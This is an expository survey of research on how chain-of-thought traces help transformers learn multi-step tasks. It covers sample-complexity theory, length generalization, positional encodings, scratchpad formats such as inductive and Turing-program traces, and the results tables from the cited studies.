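Unlike parity, most tasks don't break down into equally easy steps. Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, analyzed traces with steps of unequal difficulty. In their setting, a transformer learns from worked examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. It learns a separate function for each step and applies these functions in order. For a fixed number of steps, the total error is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the individual steps. Every worked example shows all the steps, so the transformer needs only as many examples as the hardest step requires, though each step must be learned more accurately to keep the total error within the target.

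Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications on two integers. The model had to infer the operations from ten worked examples and apply them to new numbers. They left out some intermediate results, so that the hardest step combined several operations. The table gives the success rate over 100 chains.

| Operations in the chain | Every result shown | Hardest step combines 2 | Hardest step combines 3 | Hardest step combines 4 |
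|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 35% | | |
| 4 | 88% | 22% | 16% | 6% |
| 8 | 56% | 16% | 4% | 3% |

GPT-4o did better on eight operations with every result shown (56%) than on two operations combined into one step (35%). The first column also shows that adding steps lowers accuracy even when each step is easy. The theorem does not cover this effect, because its constant depends on k and can grow exponentially with k.

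Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o parity problems on ten bits, with 100 examples in the prompt. Their trace copied the relevant bits and set the others to zero, and it helped by showing which bits mattered. With four relevant bits, the trace raised accuracy from 54% to 94%. With all ten bits relevant, the trace was just a copy of the input, and accuracy was 51% without it and 50% with it.

In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in training. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on simple facts about 1,000 invented entities and on questions that combined several facts. The combined questions in training used 90% of the entities, and those in the test used the rest. Every model in the table below answered questions about the training entities perfectly, with or without a trace, but the models' accuracy differed on the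 held-out entities.

| Task | Direct answer | Answer after a trace | Intermediate steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 entities by an attribute | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Sort 4 entities by an attribute | 4% | 83% | 98% |
| Follow 2 relations in a row | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets 2 conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |
| Find the one entity that meets 3 conditions | 0% | 7% | 84% |

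A 12-layer network is deep enough to look up two facts in a row, so the 0% for direct answers on that task must come from difficulty in learning. On the last two tasks, the models wrote mostly correct intermediate steps but still gave the wrong answer. Pengmei and colleagues attribute this to greater task complexity, since the number of candidates to check grows with the size of each matching set. The results also fit Yang and colleagues' account if the intermediate steps left the hardest part of the work to the final answer.

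### How many examples a repeated rule needs

The parity results depend on the details of one task, but *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* covers the question in general. An unknown rule from a known class F generates each token from the text before it, and the token generated at step T is the answer. The learner sees random prompts with either the final answers or the full traces, and must then predict the answers to new prompts from the same distribution.

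The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of F, a standard measure of how flexible a class of yes-or-no rules is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. If F has VC dimension d, then about d/ε examples are enough to learn a single prediction with error rate ε, up to logarithmic factors. The paper proves that learning a T-step task from final answers alone takes at most about T times as many examples, and that some classes need this many.

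*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) shows why with a simple class of rules. Each rule has its own hidden sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the start of that sequence, the rule writes the next bit. Otherwise it writes 0. Suppose T = 3 and each hidden sequence starts with 000, followed by three unknown bits p, q and r.

| Prompt | Full trace | Final answer |
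|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, p | p |
| 00 | 0, p, q | q |
| 000 | p, q, r | r |

Each final answer gives one unknown bit and nothing about the other two, whereas the full trace for 000 gives all three. For general T, there are T prompts whose final answers are independent, even though the rule for a single token has VC dimension 1.

More generally, a trace of T tokens splits into T examples of the same rule, each consisting of the text so far and the correct next token. A longer trace requires more correct predictions but also provides more examples. The 2025 analysis still had a factor of log T, which Hanneke and colleagues removed. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) then reached the best possible rate for binary tokens by training several rules on random resamples of the traces and letting them vote on each token. A single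 rule that fits all the training traces can still need the extra log T, because it has to be right at every step. The vote is right whenever most of the rules are right at that step, so different rules can be wrong at different steps.

All of this relies on using the same rule at every step. If each step could have its own rule, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to T, even with full traces.

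Learning from final answers does not always require this many examples. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, depending on the class, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in T. If F is finite, the number depends only on the logarithm of its size, not on T. A transformer with fixed-precision weights belongs to a finite class, so the number of examples needed for a given network has an upper limit, though a very high one.

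The larger difficulty in learning without the intermediate steps may be computation. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* considers rules that take a weighted sum of the last d bits and write 1 if it passes a threshold. Linear programming can find a suitable rule from full traces in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method exists for learning from final answers alone if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption.

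Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, drop the assumption that prompts come from a fixed distribution. An adversary chooses each prompt, and the learner answers and then sees either the correct answer or the full correct trace. They count the learner's total mistakes. With traces, the worst-case number of mistakes is no higher for T steps than for one. This is because the first wrong token in a trace follows correct text, so it is a mistake on a single prediction, and the one-step limit applies to such mistakes. With final answers alone, the worst-case number grows at most logarithmically with T, and for some classes it grows that fast. Traces do not always help, since for the threshold rules the number of mistakes is proportional to d² with either kind of feedback.

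### Why this does not guarantee transfer to harder instances

The number of examples needed does not depend on T, provided T is the same in training and testing. Learning to write 1,000-step traces from 1,000-step examples takes no more training traces than learning to write 10-step traces from 10-step examples. This does not show that 10-step traces teach a model to write 1,000-step ones. The statistical results also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. A rule with a 1% error rate on that distribution may be wrong on every harder prompt if harder prompts make up less than 1% of it.

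The online result allows harder prompts, but the learner may get them wrong and needs the correct answer or trace afterward. This feedback does not exist for problems that nobody can solve.

A further limitation of the parity proofs is that the model learns many easy steps in parallel and doesn't have to learn one step that it can reuse. In Kim and Suzuki's transformer, each line of the trace has its own attention weights, which depend on the line's position, so training on 31 lines doesn't change the weights for line 32.

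*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* assumes that training and test problems differ, and bounds the expected error of a chain of thought by the sum of two parts. The first is the error on the final subquestion when all the earlier steps are correct. This part is small if the subquestions of the hard problems resemble the training data. For example, a model trained on one-digit products sees them again as subquestions when it multiplies larger numbers. The second part comes from wrong intermediate answers. A wrong answer changes the next subquestion, which can lead to another wrong answer.

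How fast this added error grows depends on how much the model's answer changes when the question changes slightly (φ) and how much the next question changes when the earlier text does (δ). If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, the worst-case bound over K steps contains the factor 1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻². For ten steps, this factor is about 2 if φδ = 0.5, 9 if φδ = 1, and 511 if φδ = 2. Breaking a task into smaller steps can therefore make the final answer less reliable even while making each step easier to learn. If the model's answers or the choice of the next question can change abruptly, the paper proves that the added error can be as large as the loss allows, even for a model that answers every question almost correctly.

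Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on the cycle task, using graphs with 24 vertices in which the search always took 6 steps, then tested it on graphs of the same size in which the search took 12. The inputs had the same length and format, and finding the next vertex works the same way at every step. The model quickly reached perfect accuracy on the 6-step problems but failed on the 12-step ones. It did generalize when the researchers changed the format so that each step could use only the question and the latest state.

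## Finding the right inputs for each step in a longer text

In the cycle task, only the trace grew while the question stayed the same length, but in most tasks, including parity, both grow together. The inputs for each step are then no harder to combine, but they are harder to find, because there are more places to look and the right one may be farther away than in any training example.

### What went wrong with parity

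Anil and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022. They fine-tuned LaMDA models on running-parity scratchpads for strings of 3 to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40 bits. The models were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on longer strings.

On strings longer than any in training, the models made mistakes even in early steps that they got right on shorter strings. Small errors building up over a longer trace can't explain this, because the first few steps would still have been right.

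The layout of the text suggests a reason. Each bit takes one token, and one token separates the string from the trace, so the next bit to read is always L tokens before the end of the text, where L is the length of the string. A model has to look back 20 tokens at every step of a 20-bit problem and 40 at every step of a 40-bit problem. If it was trained only on distances up to 20, it can read the wrong bit from the first step of the 40-bit problem.

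To test this, Anil and colleagues padded the strings and traces with dummy tokens, so all texts had the same length and the next bit was always the same distance away. This also ruled out problems with learning when to stop. Padding helped, but the models still did much worse on longer strings.

They then trained models with the irrelevant tokens masked. If the string is 11011 and the model has written 100, for example, the fully masked text shows only the fourth bit, 1, and the latest state, 0. With full masking, the models generalized perfectly to longer strings. Masking the string helped more than masking the earlier states. Masking fetches the inputs for the model and leaves only the update, so these results are strong evidence that the fetching had failed. The models could learn the update easily, but their attention did not reliably pick out the right bit when there were more bits to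 choose from.

The same researchers had more success with worked examples in the prompt. They rewrote parity as a story about a coin, with lines such as "(3) Then Ward flips", and the largest LaMDA model wrote mostly correct traces for up to 20 flips after seeing much shorter examples. Anil and colleagues attribute this to learning from the prompt. But the trace also repeats the number and name that the story gives each flip, so the model could find its place by matching words. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. A more artificial version of the coin prompt generalized poorly even after fine-tuning with examples in the prompt, so the wording did matter.

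### How a transformer represents position

Attention compares tokens by their content, so most transformers add information about where each token is. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared four common methods of adding this information against using no position encoding. They trained models with 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, mostly with instances of up to length 20, and tested them at up to twice the training length.

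| Position encoding | How it works | Results on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | the model sees only the tokens before the current one | best average rank |
| T5 relative | adds a learned amount to attention for each distance, with one shared value for all large distances | close to the best |
| ALiBi | lowers attention in proportion to distance | middling |
| Rotary | rotates the compared vectors by an angle proportional to position | poor |
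| Absolute | adds a fixed wave pattern for each position | poor |

A model without position encoding can still compute each token's position. At position t, a head that attends equally to all tokens so far gives the first one a weight of 1/t, from which the model can recover t. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that one layer is enough to recover every position.

They also tested whether the choice of encoding still matters when the model uses a scratchpad. Each scratchpad step could include five parts: the digits to process, the computation, its result, the updated carry or other variable, and the input still to come. They tried including and omitting each part on six mathematical and reasoning tasks, this time training on lengths of up to 8. Whatever the format or encoding, a scratchpad helped with longer instances only on addition. There, the two best methods concentrated attention both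 on nearby tokens and on tokens far back, while ALiBi favored nearby tokens and the other two spread attention more evenly. The best methods' pattern fits addition, where each step needs both the recent carry and digits from the distant question, but a comparison of five methods can't show that it caused the difference in performance.

These rankings may not apply to large pretrained models. When Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned models with over a billion parameters, the position encodings all performed the same. The models had been pretrained on texts of 1,024 tokens, far longer than the test problems, so their training had already covered every position tested.

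Position also matters for models that repeat their layers instead of writing out steps. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that repetition extends state tracking to longer sequences only if the operations and their positions are represented suitably. Even then, accuracy approached chance on much longer sequences.

### Formats that make the lookup simple

Changing how the problem is written can remove the need to count positions. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short program in the language RASP-L gives the correct next token at every length. RASP-L's instructions correspond to operations that a transformer layer can easily learn. A program may compare two positions or move to a neighboring one, but it may not do arithmetic such as halving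 a position number. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough to rule out every shorter program that is wrong on longer inputs.

Copying shows why arithmetic on positions matters. If all the symbols are different, the model can look in the original for the symbol it just wrote and write the one that follows. Models trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly. If there are only two kinds of symbol, the last one written occurs in many places, so the model has to count to find its place. Zhou and colleagues found that models failed to copy these sequences when they were longer than the ones in training.

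For parity, they put a label before each bit. The string 1011 becomes a1 b0 c1 d1, and the trace is

+ a − c + d −

where + means even and − means odd. The trace starts at even, then names each 1 in turn and flips the sign. Each label occurs only once in the question, so the model can find its place by matching the label and then move to the next 1. The model must know enough labels for the longest string it will meet.

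Without a scratchpad, the models did no better than chance on strings five or more bits longer than those in training. With the labeled scratchpad, some models trained on up to 30 bits and all models trained on up to 40 bits solved 50-bit strings perfectly. The labeled scratchpad clearly succeeded on a task where earlier scratchpads had failed, although 50 bits is only a quarter more than 40.

A scratchpad can also make a task harder. Transformers easily learn to name the most frequent symbol in a sequence, and they generalize well without a scratchpad. When Zhou and colleagues added a scratchpad that had no short RASP-L program, training slowed and accuracy on longer sequences fell, including for the final answer.

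The conjecture is of limited use for forecasting because finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably infeasible, and because the conjecture does not predict how far a model will generalize. But it does draw attention to the mix of lengths in training. When Zhou and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another on sequences of a single length, the models did not generalize at all. Models trained on a range of lengths up to 50 counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100.

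Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, explain why a few long examples can be more informative than many short ones. For the question "does this string contain at least ten a's?", the rule "always answer no" is right on every string of nine letters or fewer, so no number of such examples can show that it is wrong. With a two-letter alphabet, the rule fails on one in 1,024 strings of length ten and about 59% of strings of length 20. Henry and colleagues prove that for transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding, there is always a length such that two models that agree on every string up to that length agree on all strings. Their theorems cover outputs that a model produces in one pass, not chains of thought.

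### Turning each step into a copy

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed a scratchpad in which each line is a copy of the previous line with a few small changes. They took the idea from Turing machines, which change one cell of their tape at a time. This is the trace for 4324 + 139:

| Line | What changes |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | the question |
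| 432e+13j (1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so the result ends in 3 and the carry is 1 |
| 43c+1d (0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, with no carry |
| 4d+b (0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^ (0,4463) | only the 4 is left |
| 4463 | the answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column that the model is adding. Each new line drops the digits marked in the previous one, so the next digits to add are always at the end of each number in the latest line. The model never has to count back through the question to find them.

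Hou and colleagues used transformers with 150 million parameters and a position encoding that suits copying. A few attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, and the others attend to the whole text without position information. They trained the models on instances of length up to 50.

| Task | Length tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiply by a one-digit number | 100 digits | 97% |
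| Multiply by a three-digit number | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fit a line by gradient descent, one data point at a time | 80 points | 95% |

For gradient descent, answers within 0.02 of the correct values counted as correct. Models trained on ten randomly generated Turing machines predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. That test covers one step at a time, so it doesn't show that the models could run a machine from start to finish.

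These results improve on those of earlier scratchpads on several tasks, but the traces are very long. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes roughly 15,000 tokens, because each of the hundred lines repeats most of the problem. Accuracy on the longest sums also varied considerably between training runs. The copying mechanism also has a weakness. In the construction that Hou and colleagues analyze, the model finds its place by matching the last n tokens with an earlier occurrence, so their proof excludes inputs in which the same n tokens occur twice. Random digits rarely contain such repeats, but a number like 111111111 does.

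At test time, the model had access to only the latest 500 tokens, which kept the amount of old text from growing without limit. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) goes further by splitting the reasoning into segments that stay about as long as those in training. In its Sudoku experiments, this method generalizes to total reasoning lengths that differ by orders of magnitude. According to the paper, this is much simpler than ordinary length generalization, which is still hard to achieve reliably when the length grows by a large factor. But short segments do not help when the question itself gets longer, as in parity.

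### The iteration head

Cabannes and colleagues examined the internals of small transformers to see how they retrieve one input per step. The models had two layers with one attention head each and were trained on strings of 1 to 32 tokens. The text consists of the input, an end-of-input marker and then the states.

For the string 1011, the bits are at positions 1 to 4, the marker is at position 5, and the states start at position 6. The correct states are 1, 1, 0, 1. When the model is about to write the third state, the last token in the text is the second state, at position 7.

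1. The head in the first layer attends to the end-of-input marker and retrieves its position, 5.
2. The feedforward network in the first layer calculates 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The head in the second layer attends to position 3 and retrieves its bit, 1.
4. The feedforward network in the second layer combines this bit with the latest state, also 1, and the model writes 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call this mechanism an iteration head. They found the predicted attention patterns in trained models, then altered the attention to test whether those patterns mattered. Accuracy stayed perfect when they forced attention into exactly this pattern, but dropped almost to chance when they blocked attention to the marker or to the next bit.

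The mechanism separates fetching inputs from combining them, so a model can reuse the fetching part when it learns a new task. Cabannes and colleagues trained a model to copy strings, then retrained only the feedforward network in its second layer on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. In another experiment, they trained a model on a calculation modulo 11 for 200 passes before switching to parity. That model needed fewer than 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 for a model trained on parity alone.

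These experiments did not test whether the models' learning transfers to longer strings. The iteration head subtracts positions, a kind of arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. The models also learned a separate vector for each position, so a network that has learned to subtract these vectors for strings of up to 32 bits has no general rule for subtracting positions outside that range. Even within the training range, models with small vectors had trouble with the subtraction. Some worked around this by storing each token together with its neighbor and attending only to every second position.

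### How attention gets diluted

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* studies a task that needs no counting, because every state has a name. In this task, called LEGO, the model gets a list of rules and a starting value. Suppose the values are the six positions of a dial, numbered 0 to 5, and the text is

b = a + 2, c = b + 5, a = 1

The model has to write b = 3 and then c = 2, since 3 + 5 = 8 and the dial returns to 0 after 5. To find c, it needs the latest answer, b = 3, and the rule with b on its right-hand side. The names are random and each belongs to only one state, so the model can find the right rule by matching the name, wherever the rule is in the list.

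The paper analyzes a transformer with one layer and no position encoding. Attention fetches the rule and the latest answer, and the feedforward network calculates the new value. In the proof, the feedforward network learns first, from one-step problems. These problems contain only the two clauses the network needs, so evenly spread attention still delivers the right inputs. The attention weights then learn from two-step problems while the feedforward network stays fixed.

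A head's attention across all clauses must add up to 1, and each irrelevant clause in a longer problem takes a small share. Suppose training has led the head to give each of the two relevant clauses W times as much attention as an irrelevant one. At the last step of a problem with L steps, the text contains 2L clauses, and the irrelevant ones together get (L − 1)/(L − 1 + W) of the attention.

| Steps in the problem | Lost attention if W = 99 | Lost attention if W = 9,999 |
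|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% |

Both models would look almost perfect on two-step problems, but at 100 steps one of them puts only half its attention on the right inputs. So how far a model generalizes depends on how strongly training on short problems concentrates its attention, including training that continues after its answers are already correct.

The paper's first length-generalization theorem applies when exactly one action leads from any state to any other. The dial has this property, since only a turn of 3 leads from 2 to 5. Training on problems with one and two steps then reduces the lost attention to at most about 1/dᶜ, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is some constant between 0 and 1. The trained model solves problems with up to about dᶜ steps. The theorem does not specify c, and this length depends heavily on it. For a vocabulary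 of 10,000, dᶜ is 100 if c = 0.5 but only 2.5 if c = 0.1. The theorem also assumes a very large vocabulary and fixes most of the attention weights at zero, so it is useful for explaining how transfer can happen but not for predicting a particular length.

### Rotations and permutations

The second theorem covers permutations that act on single symbols. In the cup example, the state is now the position of one cup, and each action rearranges all five. Of the 120 permutations in S5, 24 move a cup from position 2 to position 5. If the correct rule contains one of these 24, another rule in the list may contain a different one. Attention to this wrong rule still produces the right answer, so training is less likely to remove it. The paper calls such rules distractors.

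As a result, the theorem guarantees only that the lost attention falls below a small constant, under 1%, not that it keeps shrinking as the vocabulary grows. Doubling the number of steps at most roughly doubles the loss, which the feedforward network can tolerate. A model trained up to some length is therefore guaranteed to solve problems up to twice as long. The theorem does not prove that the model must fail on longer problems, so the evidence for an actual limit comes from the experiments.

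The number of distractors can't be the whole explanation. A randomly chosen turn of a six-position dial leads from the current state to the correct next one with probability 1/6, and for S5 the probability is nearly the same, at 24/120 or 1/5. Another difference, found in the proof, may matter more. The action and the current state contribute equally to the feedforward network's score for the right answer on the dial, but with permutations of n symbols the action contributes about n times as much as the state. This makes it harder for training to keep a good balance between attention to the rule and attention to the latest answer.

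The experiments compared C6, the six turns of the dial, with S5. Both models had one layer with two attention heads and trained on problems with five steps. The C6 model was still almost perfect at 160 steps, 32 times the training length. The S5 model generalized poorly until the researchers trained it further on its own longer traces. Since the two tasks use the same format and architecture, neither can explain the gap.

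The researchers also shuffled the rules and found that attention followed the matching names, as the theory predicts. When they increased the length from 10 to 20 steps, attention to the relevant clauses fell in both models. The S5 model lost attention to the correct rule, especially in later steps. The C6 model kept its attention to the rule fairly steady, but its attention to the latest answer was more sensitive to length than the S5 model's. The researchers conjecture that steady attention to the rule is what matters for generalization, but they did not test this by changing the attention directly.

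## Writing down a state that is enough for the next step

In the LEGO experiments, longer problems drew attention away from the one rule and the one earlier answer that each step needed. Some of the distracting text is the model's own trace, which grows with every step. A model that could see only the question and its latest state would have much less to search through, but that state would have to contain everything the next step uses from earlier steps.

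### What makes a state sufficient

A state s is sufficient if the earlier text adds nothing for a model that already has the question Q and s. If h stands for everything the model wrote before s, then

P(next state | Q, h, s) = P(next state | Q, s).

When the next step of a process depends only on its current state, mathematicians say the process has the Markov property. When we run a program by hand, the current line number and the values of all the variables are a sufficient state, because the next step doesn't depend on how the variables got their values.

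Taken literally, this definition is too easy to meet. In a task without chance or choice, the question determines the whole trace, so a state that only counted the steps would satisfy it, because the model could recompute everything from the question each time. The work would then grow with every step, which the trace was supposed to prevent. A useful state also has to let one fixed rule g find the next state with about the same small amount of work each time.

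*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) gives an example of a trace that loses the state. The task is to solve −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122.

| Operation on both sides | Equation afterward |
|---|---|
| subtract 10 | −4(2x + 13) = −132 |
| divide by −4 | 2x + 13 = 33 |
| subtract 13 | 2x = 20 |
| divide by 2 | x = 10 |

A trace with only the left column is a correct list of instructions, but it never contains the current equation. To find the equation after the second line, the model has to go back to the question and redo both operations. Writing the list takes no arithmetic, since it only undoes the operations in the question from the outside in, so the model has to work out ((−122 − 10) ÷ (−4) − 13) ÷ 2 all at once when it reaches the answer. With the right column written out, each line takes one operation on the line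 before.

### The inductive scratchpad

A model that writes a good state in its trace may still use older text, or the length of the trace, in ways that fail on longer problems. Abbe and colleagues designed the inductive scratchpad to prevent this. The text consists of the question, a marker that opens the trace, and the states, with a separator after each one. When the model writes state 8, for example, it can attend to the question and state 7, but a mask blocks states 1 to 6.

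The model also renumbers positions. If the question occupies positions 1 to 50, the latest state always starts at position 51, and the new state follows directly after it. The input for step 200 therefore has the same layout as the input for step 2, and nothing in it shows how many steps came before.

One way to train such a model is to cut each trace into separate examples, each containing the question, one state and the next state. Only the next state counts toward the loss. A ten-step trace becomes ten examples of the same rule. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, analyze worked examples in a prompt and find the largest gains when every step follows the same rule. The number of examples needed then falls roughly in proportion to the number of steps in each.

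When generating text, transformers normally store the vectors they compute for each token and reuse them later. The model could attend to state 6 while it wrote state 7, so the stored vectors for state 7 contain information from state 6. Masking state 6 afterward does not remove that information. The model has to recompute the vectors for state 7, or keep a second set, before it writes state 8.

In the cycle task, the state is the current vertex. That is enough because the question contains all the edges and both marked vertices, so the model can look up the next vertex and check whether the search is over. This inductive format generalized from 6-step searches to 12-step ones, where the ordinary scratchpad failed. Abbe and colleagues conclude that the model with the ordinary scratchpad had overfitted to the number of steps. A model that sees the whole trace can learn that the search ends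 at the sixth vertex, which was always true in training, but the inductive format hides how many steps have been taken. The comparison changes the masking and the numbering together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

For parity, one bit of state is no longer enough. With an ordinary scratchpad, the model can work out which bit comes next by counting the states it has written, but here it can't see those states. The state therefore also includes the position of the current bit. The strings have random blanks between the bits. If 1011 appears as ·1·01··1, with dots for blanks, the states are as follows.

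| Position | Bit at that position | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| end | none | 1 |

Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on strings of up to 30 bits, scattered over 60 positions. It generalized well to 50 bits, and in some training runs to 55.

The result depends on the blanks because the model learns a separate vector for each position, and it could not use position 50 if training had never put a bit there. The 30 bits in a training string can fall anywhere among the 60 positions, so training covers all of them. A 50-bit test string needs more steps, but the input, including blanks, is the same length. The experiment is good evidence that a model can repeat a step more times than it did in training, but it doesn't test whether the model can look up bits at unfamiliar positions.

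Abbe and colleagues tried two formats for addition. The first uses random blanks again, and its state holds the two current digits and their positions, the carry, and the answer so far. Models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could add numbers of 18 digits, or 20 in some runs.

The second format moves the digits so that the model doesn't need positions. Random characters fill the space before each number, and a marker, written here as a slash, shows where the number begins. At each step, the last character of each number moves to the front. For 46 + 98, the trace is:

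| First number | Second number | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| fs/46 | ih/98 | none | 0 |
| 6fs/4 | 8ih/9 | 4 | 1 |
| 46fs/ | 98ih/ | 44 | 1 |
| | | 144 | |

The next digits to add are always at the right-hand end, and the addition is finished when both slashes reach that end. Each state contains both numbers in full, so the model can discard even the question. After training on numbers of up to 4 digits, the median model could add 26-digit numbers, and some runs reached 30 digits.

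This jump is much larger than the one for parity, but the filler makes it less surprising. Every training example has the same total length, so a model that has only added four-digit numbers has still practiced moving the characters of full-length strings. Abbe and colleagues compare their format with an earlier scratchpad that also shortens the problem at each step but leaves old states visible. With that scratchpad, generalization went from 10 digits to 12 or 13. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that masking old states helps.

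### How much of the state a step has to read

A state can be sufficient and still be hard to use. Xiao and Liu (2025), in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths*, show this with an addition trace that rewrites the whole line at each step. After one column, 123 + 567 becomes

123+567= c0

where c means "carry 1". The next step adds 2, 6 and the carry, and writes a 9. The line is a sufficient state, since the answer has one digit so far and the second column must come next. But the model has to count to find that column.

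Xiao and Liu ask whether a few short windows of text could determine the next symbol without any counting. They take three windows with three symbols each: 123, 567, and the blank, c and 0 at the end. In this sum, they go with a 9. But the line

12342+45678= c0

contains the same three windows, and here the next digit is 2, because 4 + 7 + 1 = 12. A model that relies on these windows has to get one of the two sums wrong. Larger windows don't solve the problem, because longer numbers can produce the same conflict.

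A second row of symbols under the line solves this by marking the two digits to add next and the place for the result. The same digits without these marks no longer match. Xiao and Liu call a format (n, r)-consistent if n windows of r neighboring symbols are always enough to determine each symbol of the next line, however far apart the windows are. Tagged addition is (3, 3)-consistent. In their parity format, the running parity is written beside the next bit, so a single window of two symbols is enough.

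They prove that for every consistent format, some transformer with n layers carries out each step correctly at any length. They do not prove that training finds such a transformer, but their trained models did well.

| Task | Longest in training | Longest in the test | Accuracy on the longest test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 7 bits | 99 bits | 100% |
| Addition with tags | 7 digits | 20 digits | 100% |
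| Multiplication with tags | 5 digits | 10 digits | 100% |

Addition without tags failed on longer numbers. Division with tags was less than 100% accurate on some test sets, and errors appeared in other tasks when Xiao and Liu tested even longer problems. For the tagged arithmetic tasks, they also built the condition into the network: every other layer could attend only to a window of r symbols, and the layers in between used no position information. Someone also has to design the tags for each task, and multiplication needs eleven rows. Xiao and Liu describe an automatic method for finding a consistent format, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

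### How often to write the state

Repeating the full state at every step makes traces long. Nadgir and colleagues tested writing it less often by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50,000 equations. The traces listed every operation but gave the current equation only once every k operations, with k from 1 to 7, or not at all.

| Training format | Accuracy |
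|---|---|
| Equation after every operation | 97.3% |
| Operations only | 58.7% |
| Answer only | 56.4% |

Accuracy fell as the traces included fewer equations. Traces that listed only operations were hardly better than no trace, perhaps because they left all the arithmetic for the end. Traces with more equations contain more tokens, so Nadgir and colleagues also compared models trained on the same number of tokens. In that comparison, the model that wrote every equation had only 24,536 examples, and its accuracy barely changed.

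A second task used stories with 20 actions, in which people move objects and leave rooms. The model had to answer questions such as where someone would look for an object that another person had moved while they were away. Models that restated each line and then the full state of the relevant people and objects were right 86.6% of the time. Models that restated each line and described only what it changed were right 43.8% of the time, with traces of roughly similar length (a median of 648 tokens against 852). Models that wrote only the key sentences were right 69.4% of the time, with a median of 38 tokens. So the extra tokens can't explain the benefit of writing the state.

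However, writing a sufficient state did not keep the model accurate far beyond its training range. The model that wrote every equation had fairly stable accuracy on problems of up to 12 operations, the most in training, but its accuracy dropped on longer ones. Unlike the inductive scratchpad, this format left older states visible and did not renumber positions. Longer problems also begin with larger equations than any in training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the drop.

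Nadgir and colleagues then intervened in the traces, replacing the model's next operation with some probability by a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution for x, but a model that works step by step has to undo it.

| When the model writes the equation | Chance of a random operation | Problems solved | Share of solved problems with an inserted operation |
|---|---|---|---|
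| After every operation | 20% | 333 | 26% |
| After every operation | 30% | 190 | 34% |
| Never | 20% | 473 | 65% |
| Never | 30% | 428 | 79% |

The model that never wrote the equation was much more robust, but mainly because its answer depended little on the trace. Even without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect steps, and with interference the share reached 35%. For the model that wrote every equation, the share never exceeded 3%. When Nadgir and colleagues inserted an equation from a different problem, models that wrote the state often went on to solve that one. A model that works only from the latest state should behave this way, but this also means that a mistake in one state passes into all the later ones.

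Nadgir and colleagues recommend writing the state at moderate intervals to balance accuracy and robustness. But their test favors models that ignore their traces, because the inserted operations never change the answer. Such models can't use their traces to solve problems too long for a single pass.

Another option is to train the network to represent the state internally without writing it down. *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) does this with small extra networks that predict the correct state from a transformer's hidden vectors during training. One task is to name the cells of a sheet of paper that have holes after the sheet is folded and punched. The models trained on one to four folds. The table shows how often they were exactly right with five to eight folds, and with five to eight shifts in a similar task about shifting the rows and columns of a grid.

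| Position encoding | State supervision | Folding | Grid shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | no | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Absolute | yes | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Rotary | no | 65.1% | 57.5% |
| Rotary | yes | 66.7% | 59.8% |

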